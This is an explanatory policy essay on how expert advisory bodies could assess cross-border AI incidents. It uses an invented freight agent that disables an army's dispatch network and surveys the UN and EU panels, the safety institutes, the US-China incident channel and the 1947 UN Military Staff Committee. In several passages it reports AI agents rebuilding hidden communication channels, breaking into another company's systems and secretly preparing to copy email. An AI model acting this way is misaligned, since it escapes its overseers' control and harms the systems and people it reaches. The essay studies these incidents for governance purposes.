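# Standing Expert Advisory Bodies for AI Incidents: How They Reach Assessments and Why They Stall

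## What an expert advisory body does in an AI incident

An expert advisory body is a group of military or technical specialists that advises a political council but cannot bind it. Governments use such groups when a decision depends on facts that diplomats cannot check themselves. Some expert committees at the World Health Organization (WHO) date from its founding in 1948 (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is also a permanent institution of broadly this kind.

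An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm, whether by malfunction, misuse or unauthorised action. If the harm crosses a border or reaches a military network, a council of governments, most obviously the UN Security Council, may have to act. It first needs an assessment, meaning a finding on what happened, why, how serious it is and how sure the experts are. The Security Council has no regular way to get one. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, puts the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among five gaps in how the Security Council handles AI. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, reached much the same conclusion about new technology in general.

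### An invented incident

Suppose a company in State A builds an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a long chain of actions with little human intervention. The company sets the agent to find cheaper freight routes for its customers. One night the agent enters a dispatch network in State B and disables most of it. State B's army uses that network to move fuel and spare parts, and by morning its convoys have stopped near a disputed border. State B's generals suspect a cyberattack, while State A's government says it learned of the incident from the news. State B asks the Council to meet.

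An expert body has to establish what happened. State B's engineers can see that someone with a valid password deleted the dispatch tables, but they cannot see the agent or its instructions. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, reports that investigators frequently cannot tell which system took part, how it had been modified, or where else it runs. An op-ed, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes a minimum record covering the task assigned, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Most of the problem in the invented case is that the company in State A has the information about the task, while State B has the information about the effects.

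The Council would also want to know whether the incident is still going on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity in its own systems to 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. A clean-up does not show that an incident is over, either. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a commentary on the same case, recounts that a clean-up between training and testing had wiped the agents' private communication channels, and that the agents rebuilt them because training had reinforced the behaviour. A restored dispatch network in State B would therefore be weak evidence that the incident would not resume the following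 night.

The generals care most about whether a person ordered it. State A's intelligence service might have directed the agent, a third party might have hijacked it, or it might have acted on no one's instruction. The same tables would have been deleted in each case. Three US agencies now treat the last case as a separate category. Eurasia Review reports that voluntary practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Such incidents are plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, though it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

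Even a firm answer on orders does not establish who is responsible. Attribution means finding which system, operator or state was responsible, and an investigator may identify one but not another. The agent may run on a model from one firm, adapted by another and deployed by a third. The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep such firms from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say the fault lay elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has told the Security Council that "the answer must never be 'the algorithm did it'", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. That principle is clear, but it does not help an investigator decide which of the three firms, or which government, to look at.

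The body's assessments of how bad an incident could get and what would stop it are forecasts, which need different evidence from its other assessments. If the company has sold the same agent to freight firms in twenty countries, another network could fail tomorrow. State B can cut the network off from the internet, but that would leave its convoys where they are. The company may still be able to withdraw the agent, but someone outside the company would have to confirm that it had.

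Some legal definitions would not cover the event. The Future Society compares several definitions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, counts any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure, and uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for circumstances that could plausibly lead to such an event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged harms and near misses. The EU's AI Act is narrower. It requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be serious and irreversible, so a dispatch network that comes back after two days may not qualify. California's SB 53 focuses on the model's conduct, such as evading its developer's control. These definitions differ most on near misses. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* reports that participants at a 2024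 workshop could not tell whether the UN's proposals covered near misses. The proposals should cover them. In November 2026, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Any government would want to know about this, even though nobody was harmed.

### Facts, significance, response

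These questions lead to three separate jobs, which people often confuse. The first is to find the facts. The second is to judge from those facts how serious the event is, whether it will recur, and what it shows about similar systems. The third is to decide how to respond.

In the Hugging Face case, people largely agree on what happened but disagree about what it shows. Hundreds of agents, given test tasks that were partly impossible, found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts convened by the General Assembly, drew on these events to warn that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and to conceal what they do. The warning appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the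 panel's first thematic brief. Social Europe drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the agents had no goals of their own, that they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, and that responsibility stays with the people who set it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how much the incidents support the stronger claim. That is a fair question, because more detail about July 2026 would not by itself settle what "a goal of one's own" means.

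One strength of the panel's brief is that it defines loss of control (humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system) and separates what the incident shows from what might follow. Readers can therefore accept its account of the incident even if they reject its view of what might follow. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its own uncertainty as reassurance either.

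In the invented incident, one fact is that the agent used a leaked password at 01:40 without prior instruction from a person. One judgment of significance is that other copies of the agent will probably do the same within weeks. The response might be a demand that State A suspend the product, a request that State B hold its forces back, sanctions, or nothing. Judging significance falls partly to experts and partly to politicians. Engineers can estimate the chance of a repeat, but the Security Council decides whether the event is a "threat to the peace", the finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter that allows coercive measures. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the implications of AI for that test remain underdeveloped.

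Keeping the assessment of facts separate from the decision about how to respond matters because opponents of a response tend to attack the facts. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) observe in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that actors who dislike where an assessment leads will play up its uncertainties to damage its credibility. If State A expects sanctions to follow automatically from a finding that "the agent did it", its experts will dispute the 01:40 timestamp.

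The first two jobs follow a procedure. A referral is the formal step that puts an incident before the experts, and State B's request for a meeting does not yet count as one. The rules may first require the incident to meet escalation criteria, the tests that decide whether it is serious enough for referral. The members who then examine it may be independent experts, who serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions, or instructed delegates, who represent a government and take the positions it orders. They may adopt their text by consensus, which means no member objects. Unanimity is stricter because every member must agree. A member who cannot accept the main finding may record a dissent, a minority view that accompanies it.

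### Why the experts do not decide

Advice is usually kept separate from decisions to protect it from political bias, because readers discount a finding when they believe that interests shaped it. Cash and colleagues describe the border between science and politics as something people negotiate and maintain because it provides this protection and settles who has authority over what. The mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI follows the same logic. The panel's July report (2026) calls its role "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which leaves it free to describe a danger without telling governments what to do about it.

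A more practical reason for keeping the body advisory is that it needs access. Government AI safety institutes examine unreleased models because companies let them, and The Future Society argues that enforcement powers would undermine that voluntary arrangement. The company in State A might open its logs to engineers who can only write a report, but it would send lawyers to meet them if they could also fine it. Another reason is that governments have to bear the consequences if the Council presses State B to stand its army down and the agent strikes again. Machine learning experts have no special insight into how much risk State B should accept.

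The separation has drawbacks. The people who best understand the systems cannot compel anyone to act, while regulators who can often lack the skill to use their powers, and The Future Society finds few mechanisms that connect the two. Experts who work too far from officials may also answer a question that nobody asked. Gopinathan and colleagues describe the old "linear" model, in which scientists deliver a study and policy follows, as much contested. In the newer model, scientists and officials negotiate beforehand what information the decision needs and what will count as evidence. In the invented incident, the Council would write the questions, including "can the company switch it off?", and then take no part in answering them.

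### Standing and ad hoc bodies

A standing body has its members, rules and staff in place before an incident, whereas governments form an ad hoc body afterwards. The first argument for a standing body is that it can respond faster. The Future Society notes that the working relationships and practised routines of crisis response take years to develop, and that doubt about who is in charge wastes critical time. With an ad hoc body, the Council would have to agree on a mandate, a chair, members and terms of access while the convoys wait at the border.

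Rules are easier to settle before anyone knows whom they will favour. A body formed after an incident would have to agree on its rules when each state had already worked out which expert would hurt it. Loose rules also cause confusion later about the status of a body's reports. WHO convenes ad hoc technical meetings that are not meant to produce formal recommendations, but Gopinathan and colleagues found that people sometimes promote the results as official WHO advice. This happened with a 2016 meeting report that recommended a tax on sugary drinks. In a military crisis, confusion over whether a document is the body's finding or some members' opinion would be far more dangerous.

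Trust may be the largest advantage of a standing body over an ad hoc one, which has no track record. Most diplomats cannot judge a forensic analysis of an AI agent. Cash and colleagues explain that people in this position look instead at the process, at who took part, and at whether the organisation has been right before.

Standing bodies also have three disadvantages. One is capture, where experts come to serve those who pay, appoint or supply them. The 35 senior WHO staff whom Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed thought that a fully independent committee needs autonomy from the institutions that convene it, fund it, employ its members or receive its advice. An AI body would also need distance from the developers whose logs it depends on. Ad hoc bodies face the same pressures, but a standing body faces them for years rather than months.

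The second drawback of a standing body is that it can sit idle. The UN's Military Staff Committee, which the Charter created to advise the Security Council, has had little real work since the late 1940s. Without cases, members' skills fade. The Future Society describes organisations whose incident plans exist only on paper. Their staff trained so long ago that they have forgotten the procedure, or newer systems have made it obsolete. Regular assessments would keep people in practice, but the Royal Society workshop warned that attracting and retaining talent for very frequent ones may take significant resources.

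The last drawback is fixed membership. A panel chosen for its knowledge of language models may include nobody who knows how an army dispatches fuel. An AI body could copy WHO's partial remedy, which is to keep permanent rules and staff but draw a committee for a particular subject from broad panels of experts on call.

### What makes an assessment authoritative

An assessment is authoritative when governments with opposed interests accept it as the factual basis for a decision, even if they dislike it. The usual test comes from David Cash and colleagues' *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which argues that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to work when they strengthen the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. Information is salient if it is relevant to the decision, credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically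 adequate, and legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased, respected the parties' different values and treated opposing views fairly.

The 2002 working paper shows why all three are needed by starting with one scientist advising one official. The only difficulty there is relevance, since the scientist has to know what the official must decide. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to choose whom to believe, so credibility also matters. If a second official with other interests joins, both officials will ask whether the process was fair. A council of rival governments is an extreme form of this last situation.

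Cash and colleagues add that each condition has a threshold, and an assessment that falls below one can fail even if it does well on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance because the treaty parties it was written for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had problems with legitimacy when participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

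An assessment of the invented incident can fail in each of these ways. Suppose State A's national laboratory, with full access to the company's logs, establishes within four days that the agent acted without instruction. The work is sound and answers the Council's most urgent question, but State B rejects it because State A investigated itself. Now suppose a balanced international panel reaches the same conclusion with the same rigour, eleven months later. Both states accept the process and the science, but the Council made its decision in the first week. Finally, suppose the balanced panel reports in four days without seeing the logs, and infers from State B's network records that no person was involved. The process is fair and the report is timely, but any competent engineer can see that the records do not support the inference.

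Each audience judges these conditions for itself, so one government may find an assessment credible while another dismisses it. The 2002 paper draws its evidence from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where nobody was hiding military secrets or accusing a neighbour of an attack. *Volcano alert level systems* applies the same test to crisis advice, where experts and officials differ over what counts as reliable evidence and how to express uncertainty. That setting is closer to the case of State A and State B, although no government represents the source of the danger.

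Improving one condition can weaken another. If the Council adds officials from both states to the panel, State B may accept the process, but outside engineers may start to suspect that the finding was negotiated. If the Council excludes the officials, the science looks more independent, but the panel may spend its four days on how the agent was trained when the Council needed to know whether it was still running. Some measures help with two conditions at once. If engineers from both states watch the panel copy the company's logs, State B has less reason to suspect the process, and everyone has more reason to trust the evidence.

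## The bodies that could assess an AI incident at the end of 2026

If State B had asked the Council for an expert finding in December 2026, no existing body would have had the job of producing one. Some come close. The UN and the European Union each have a scientific panel on AI. An international group of experts advises on a regular AI safety report, and several governments run institutes that test AI models. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but neither has said who would answer it.

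### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks like the natural choice because every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which created the panel through Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

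These rules protect the panel from domination by one country, but they did not win US support. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, and the United States was one of the two against. The United States matters most for access because many of the companies whose logs an investigator would need are American. A US government that disliked a finding could cite the country's vote against the list.

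The panel's task under the resolution is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It presents a summary each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all governments. The first report came out in July 2026, the month of the first Dialogue in Geneva. On the morning after State B's convoys stop, the panel has no research on the incident to synthesise. Its brief on loss of control is the closest it has come to assessing an incident, and in that brief it interpreted events that others had already investigated.

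The resolution does not let the panel demand information from a company or a government, though the panel could read whatever State A's company chose to publish. The resolution also has no procedure for ruling on a disputed event. The Security Council could invite the panel's co-chairs to speak, as it has invited other AI experts since 2023, but the two would be giving their own views, not an assessment that 40 members had examined and adopted.

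The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. This limit is hard to apply to the invented incident, in which a civilian agent stopped an army's convoys. On a narrow reading, the panel could discuss the agent but not the convoys. A government could keep the panel out by saying that the damaged network was military, and it could refuse to explain why.

### The EU's scientific panel

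The European Union's panel has a narrower subject and much stronger connections. The AI Act set it up to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI providers.

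The panel's most important tool is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the Act. The panel can send one to the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The members vote on an alert under the rules in the Implementing Regulation. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons for suspicion.

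The EU panel differs from the UN's in what can follow an alert. The Commission can demand documents from the company. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, including through its source code, and appoint panel members to do the evaluation. It can ultimately require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks. This link to the Commission partly closes the gap that The Future Society found between expertise and enforcement. It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert, so nobody knows how quickly these steps would follow.

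The arrangement still fits the hypothetical incident badly. The freight agent is a product built on a general-purpose model, so the panel would have to show that the risk came from the underlying model and reached the EU. If neither State A nor State B is an EU member, the only connection might be that the same model is sold in Europe. The alert goes to the Commission, so State B would be reading the conclusions of another jurisdiction's regulator, which has its own dealings with the company.

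Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption therefore covers a targeting system that fires on the wrong convoy, but not a freight agent sold to ordinary customers, even if that agent stops an army. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so the panel could examine the freight agent and still have no right to see the army's network records. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI goes further and excludes all matters of national defence.

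### The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated the members of its Expert Advisory Panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers control the text. A government's nominee can therefore object but cannot block publication, which is a sensible arrangement for an incident body to copy.

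The report also shows that a group like this can publish more often than once a year. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. But the group reviews evidence about general-purpose AI as a whole. Nobody can refer an incident to it, and it cannot make a company hand over logs.

The government institutes are closer to the technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to a network founded in 2024 that also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the EU. The network has run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same system and work out why their results differ. An investigation would need this skill, because engineers from State A and State B will probably get different results too.

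The institutes in the network run joint tests, but each reports to its own government, and the network has no procedure for reaching a joint finding on what caused an incident. China is not a member. In a dispute between the United States and China, the Chinese government would see a network that includes an American institute and is made up largely of American allies, however good the testing was.

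The institutes have one advantage over the two panels, because no general rule keeps them away from military questions. In November 2024 the US institute formed a task force on national security testing with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies. The people best placed to understand a failure in a military system may therefore already work in or near these institutes. But they work for one side's government, which decides what anyone else sees.

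### The US–China incident channel

The only arrangement that connects the two leading AI powers came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the same two commitments from the White House fact sheet. The fact sheet called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, and claimed that both sides had agreed to use that term, while Xinhua's report used "AI".

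The published accounts do not define an incident. This is a more serious problem than the difference in name, which does little harm. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trade officials had prepared the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met shortly before the summit and agreed on what Bessent called an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names both men as leads of the first AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which will also handle the follow-up. It was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, but officials from the two governments had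 already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

The trade forum already meets and its leaders can reach their presidents quickly, but using it ties the AI channel to the trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new US limits on chip sales days before the November summit and a Chinese threat of countermeasures. If the trade talks broke down, the AI channel could stall for reasons unrelated to AI.

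### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

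Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The officials' dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants in online and in-person meetings. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is not publicly clear whether the officials met on the 27th. The leaders did talk about AI in November, but there is no public sign of a working channel.

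Trump and Xi also reached an understanding about military AI in Shenzhen, but its scope is unclear. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

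No written statement from the talks included the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Joe Biden reached a firmer agreement with Xi in Lima in November 2024, and the White House put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An expert body could quote that statement, but it could not determine whether an autonomous drone had broken the Shenzhen understanding, because there is no text to compare the drone's conduct with.

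### Who stands behind the channel

Neither government has named any technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise follow-through. Without them, approval by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The United States could use its Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the evaluations, and China has several laboratories that test models. Both sides therefore probably have the capacity, but they lack an instruction to use it for this purpose and a rule about what each side's engineers may show the other's.

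If State A and State B had such a channel, an official in State A could call and say that the agent acted on its own, but State B's generals have already heard that from State A. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

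The sender of an alert also has an interest in the answer. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management, and "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In a future warning, Washington would probably also blame a company for losing control of its product and say the government had nothing to do with it. That could well be true, but Beijing would still want someone other than the US Treasury to confirm it.

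### Three ideas of what the channel is for

Much of the public discussion treats the channel as a crisis hotline, and Berkowitz reports that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". A hotline is quick to build because it needs little more than a line and a person at each end, but it is also easy to ignore. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the real questions are who sits at each end and whether the text defines an incident. Each of his examples (a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash) would need a different person to answer the call.

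A second idea borrows from public health, where the International Health Regulations require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a similar system for AI. China and the United States would agree on which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what follows if a government fails to report. The article argues persuasively that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risk is changing.

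The comparison with health fails because of who receives the report. A government with an outbreak reports to WHO. The United States and China would report directly to each other, and a prompt, detailed account of how an AI system failed would also expose the reporting country's weaknesses to a rival. That would give security ministries a stronger reason to hesitate than the fear of travel bans gives health ministries.

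The third idea is to agree on definitions first. Bessent said in September that he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are", and he mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Yuyuan Tantian also lists this task first, saying the two sides should decide what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The article also cites someone involved in China's negotiations, who said that time was short in September and that both sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

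A shared vocabulary is probably the best place to begin, though it is slow to negotiate and would not tell State B what happened at 01:40. Scientists can work on it without seeing anyone's secrets, and a duty to report "serious incidents" requires both sides to use the phrase in the same way. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, would go further and have the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is meant to prevent incidents, but records of pre-release tests would also help anyone investigating one later.

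None of these plans provides for an independent assessment of an incident. A hotline carries one government's claim to the other. A notification puts the claim in a standard form, and a vocabulary makes it easier to understand, but State B still has to decide whether to believe it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A small joint technical group would require much less than either.

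### Earlier proposals for an incident body

People have been proposing such groups for years. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 after a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It gave captains rules for manoeuvring near each other and required regular meetings where naval officers from both sides could go through the year's incidents in private. Horowitz and Scharre wanted comparable rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet other countries' forces.

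Their proposal addresses what the newer bodies leave out, because it starts from military systems and has professionals from both sides meet in person. But a captain in 1972 could see the other ship and signal to it, and afterwards he could explain why he had turned. The explanation for an autonomous vessel's turn is in its software and sensor logs, which a navy will not want to hand over. An officer at the annual meeting could describe the vessel's track without being able to prove what caused it.

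The United States and China already have a forum of this type. Under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. If an autonomous Chinese boat hit an American one, these officers would be a more natural group to discuss it than the trade officials who lead the AI dialogue. But disputes unrelated to safety at sea can stop the meetings. China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024, nearly two years later.

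Later proposals are mostly civilian. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) described several possible organisations, including a commission that would build expert agreement on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. The UN panel now does much of that work. *The AI Power Paradox* (Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, 2023) called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. This would have been closer to an incident body, because its task was to keep an AI crisis from spreading. It would have needed the cooperation of national regulators, which most countries did not yet have.

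The most promising of the later plans came from a group of Chinese and Western researchers who met in Venice in September 2024 under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety. They recommended that each state create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that an international body bring these authorities together to agree on matters such as incident reporting and contingency plans. Technical staff would then handle communication on both sides. The statement is brief, though, and does not settle what would happen if two authorities examined the same logs and disagreed about the cause.

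California may offer a smaller route in the meantime. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could go first to build trust. Many of the leading developers are based there, which makes the idea more plausible, but the state has no authority over the Pentagon.

### The military gap

Governments have good reasons for keeping civilian experts away from their weapons, and the UN panel might not exist without its non-military limit. But in an incident, the limit means that experts have to know an agent was civilian before they may examine it. State B's generals want to find out whether the agent was working for State A's intelligence service. A body with this limit cannot start work on that question, because it would need the answer first.

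A Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, which decide by consensus. Their task is to work out what a future agreement on such weapons might contain, and they have no mandate to investigate what a particular weapon did.

The table compares the functions that State B's request would require with what each body can do.

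| Function | UN panel | EU panel | Expert Advisory Panel | Safety institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about a particular model or incident | Can publish a brief | Qualified alert | No | To their own governments | Planned |
| Obtain a company's private data | No | Through the Commission | No | If the company agrees | Not stated |
| Examine a military system | Excluded | Excluded if the system is exclusively military | No | For their own governments | Not stated |
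| Obtain records from an affected army | No | No | No | Only from their own | Not stated |
| Issue a finding on cause jointly with a rival's experts | No procedure | No | No | No procedure | Not stated |
| Report an assessment to the Security Council | Only by invitation | No | No | No | No |

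## Who sits on the body: independent experts or government delegates

If the Council created a body to handle State B's request, it would first have to choose between independent experts and instructed delegates as members. Governments usually want delegates on military questions, and they have decent reasons. An officer from State B can ask his own army for its network records. He knows how long a brigade can last without fuel, and he can warn his colleagues which findings his government would reject. A professor of computer science can do none of this. However, the officer has to follow his orders even when the evidence supports a conclusion his government does not want.

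The UN's Military Staff Committee is the fullest test of a committee of government delegates. It is the only expert committee that the UN Charter creates for the Security Council, and it produced one substantial report, in 1947.

### A committee of senior officers

Article 47 of the UN Charter gives the seats on the Military Staff Committee to the chiefs of staff of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) or their representatives. According to *The Security Council*, a United Nations yearbook chapter, the committee advises the Council on the military needs of keeping the peace, on the use and command of any forces the Council has, and on arms control. If those forces went into action, the committee would also direct their strategy. It may invite another UN member to take part when its work requires that country's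 help.

In practice the chiefs sent senior officers in their place, including the American general Matthew Ridgway. The chair passes to a different delegation every month, so nobody holds it long enough to get a difficult text agreed.

The officers first met in London on 3 February 1946. On 16 February the Security Council gave them their first task, studying Article 43 of the Charter from the military point of view and making recommendations. Under Article 43, UN members promise to supply armed forces, assistance and facilities when the Security Council calls for them. Each country was supposed to sign an agreement fixing what it would provide, how ready its units would be and roughly where they would be based. The agreements would have given the Security Council armed forces on call, which the League of Nations never had.

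Little happened for most of a year. In December 1946 the General Assembly urged the Security Council to hurry, and in February 1947 the Security Council gave the officers a deadline of 30 April. It also narrowed their first task to recommending the basic principles on which to organise the force.

### Forty-one articles

The officers met the deadline with a report of 41 articles. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official digest of practice under the Charter, reprints them all and notes which delegations accepted each text. All five delegations accepted 25 articles outright. The Soviet delegation accepted two more on a condition. For the other 14, the committee could only print the competing positions and name the delegations that held them.

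The 25 agreed articles settled some substantive points. The permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and nobody would urge a country to enlarge its armed forces in order to contribute. Only the Security Council could order the force into action, and national commanders would keep the right to communicate directly with their own governments. Article 37, though agreed, still needed a note on its wording. It put the forces under the "control" of the Security Council, and the note specified which French and Russian words to use for "control", since the nearest equivalents differ in strength.

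The Soviet Union stood alone against the other four delegations on nine of the 14 disputed articles. The delegations divided differently on the other five. France and China wanted the right to take their troops back in "national emergencies", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refused. France sided with the Soviet Union on how to supply the troops. The American, Soviet and Chinese officers wanted to provide only for an overall commander, while the British and French also wanted separate commanders for land, sea and air. The delegations produced three different texts on bases and another three on where to station the troops when they were not in action.

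Readers of the report could therefore see exactly who disagreed with whom, but on these 14 points the Security Council received something like a set of dissents without a main finding.

### Equal or comparable

The disagreement over Article 11, on how much each of the five permanent members should contribute, did the most damage. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted each member to make a "comparable" overall contribution, but the mix of land, sea and air forces could differ widely. The Soviet Union wanted "equality" in both overall strength and composition, though the Security Council could make exceptions by special decision if a permanent member asked.

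The two texts would have produced very different forces. Suppose the Security Council wanted 1,000 aircraft from the five permanent members. Under the Soviet text, each would owe 200. If China could spare only 50, and nobody could urge it to build more, equal shares would limit the total to 250. The Security Council could make an exception for China, but any permanent member could veto it. Under the other text, the United States could send 600 aircraft and China could send infantry.

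When the Security Council debated the report, the Brazilian representative, João Carlos Muniz, objected that equality would reduce the air and naval contributions of the strongest powers to the level of the weakest (UN Security Council, *Hundred and fortieth meeting*, 1947). He thought the Soviet text sacrificed a workable force for prestige.

Muniz was right about the military effect, but the Soviet Union had reasons beyond vanity for its position. A country that supplies most of the aircraft and ships has a lot of influence over which operations are possible. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, argued that "comparable" contributions would give some states a predominant position and might let them use the force for their own ends. There was also no agreed way to decide how many infantry divisions were comparable to an aircraft carrier, so a government that distrusted the Americans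 had reason to prefer a rule it could check by counting.

The dispute over equality in article 11 also held up two articles whose wording was not in dispute. Article 7 provided for the Security Council to estimate, with the committee's help, the total strength it needed, and article 8 allowed it to change that total later by further agreements. The Soviet officers accepted both texts, but only if the other four accepted equality in article 11. The four refused, so both articles remained unresolved and the Security Council never discussed them.

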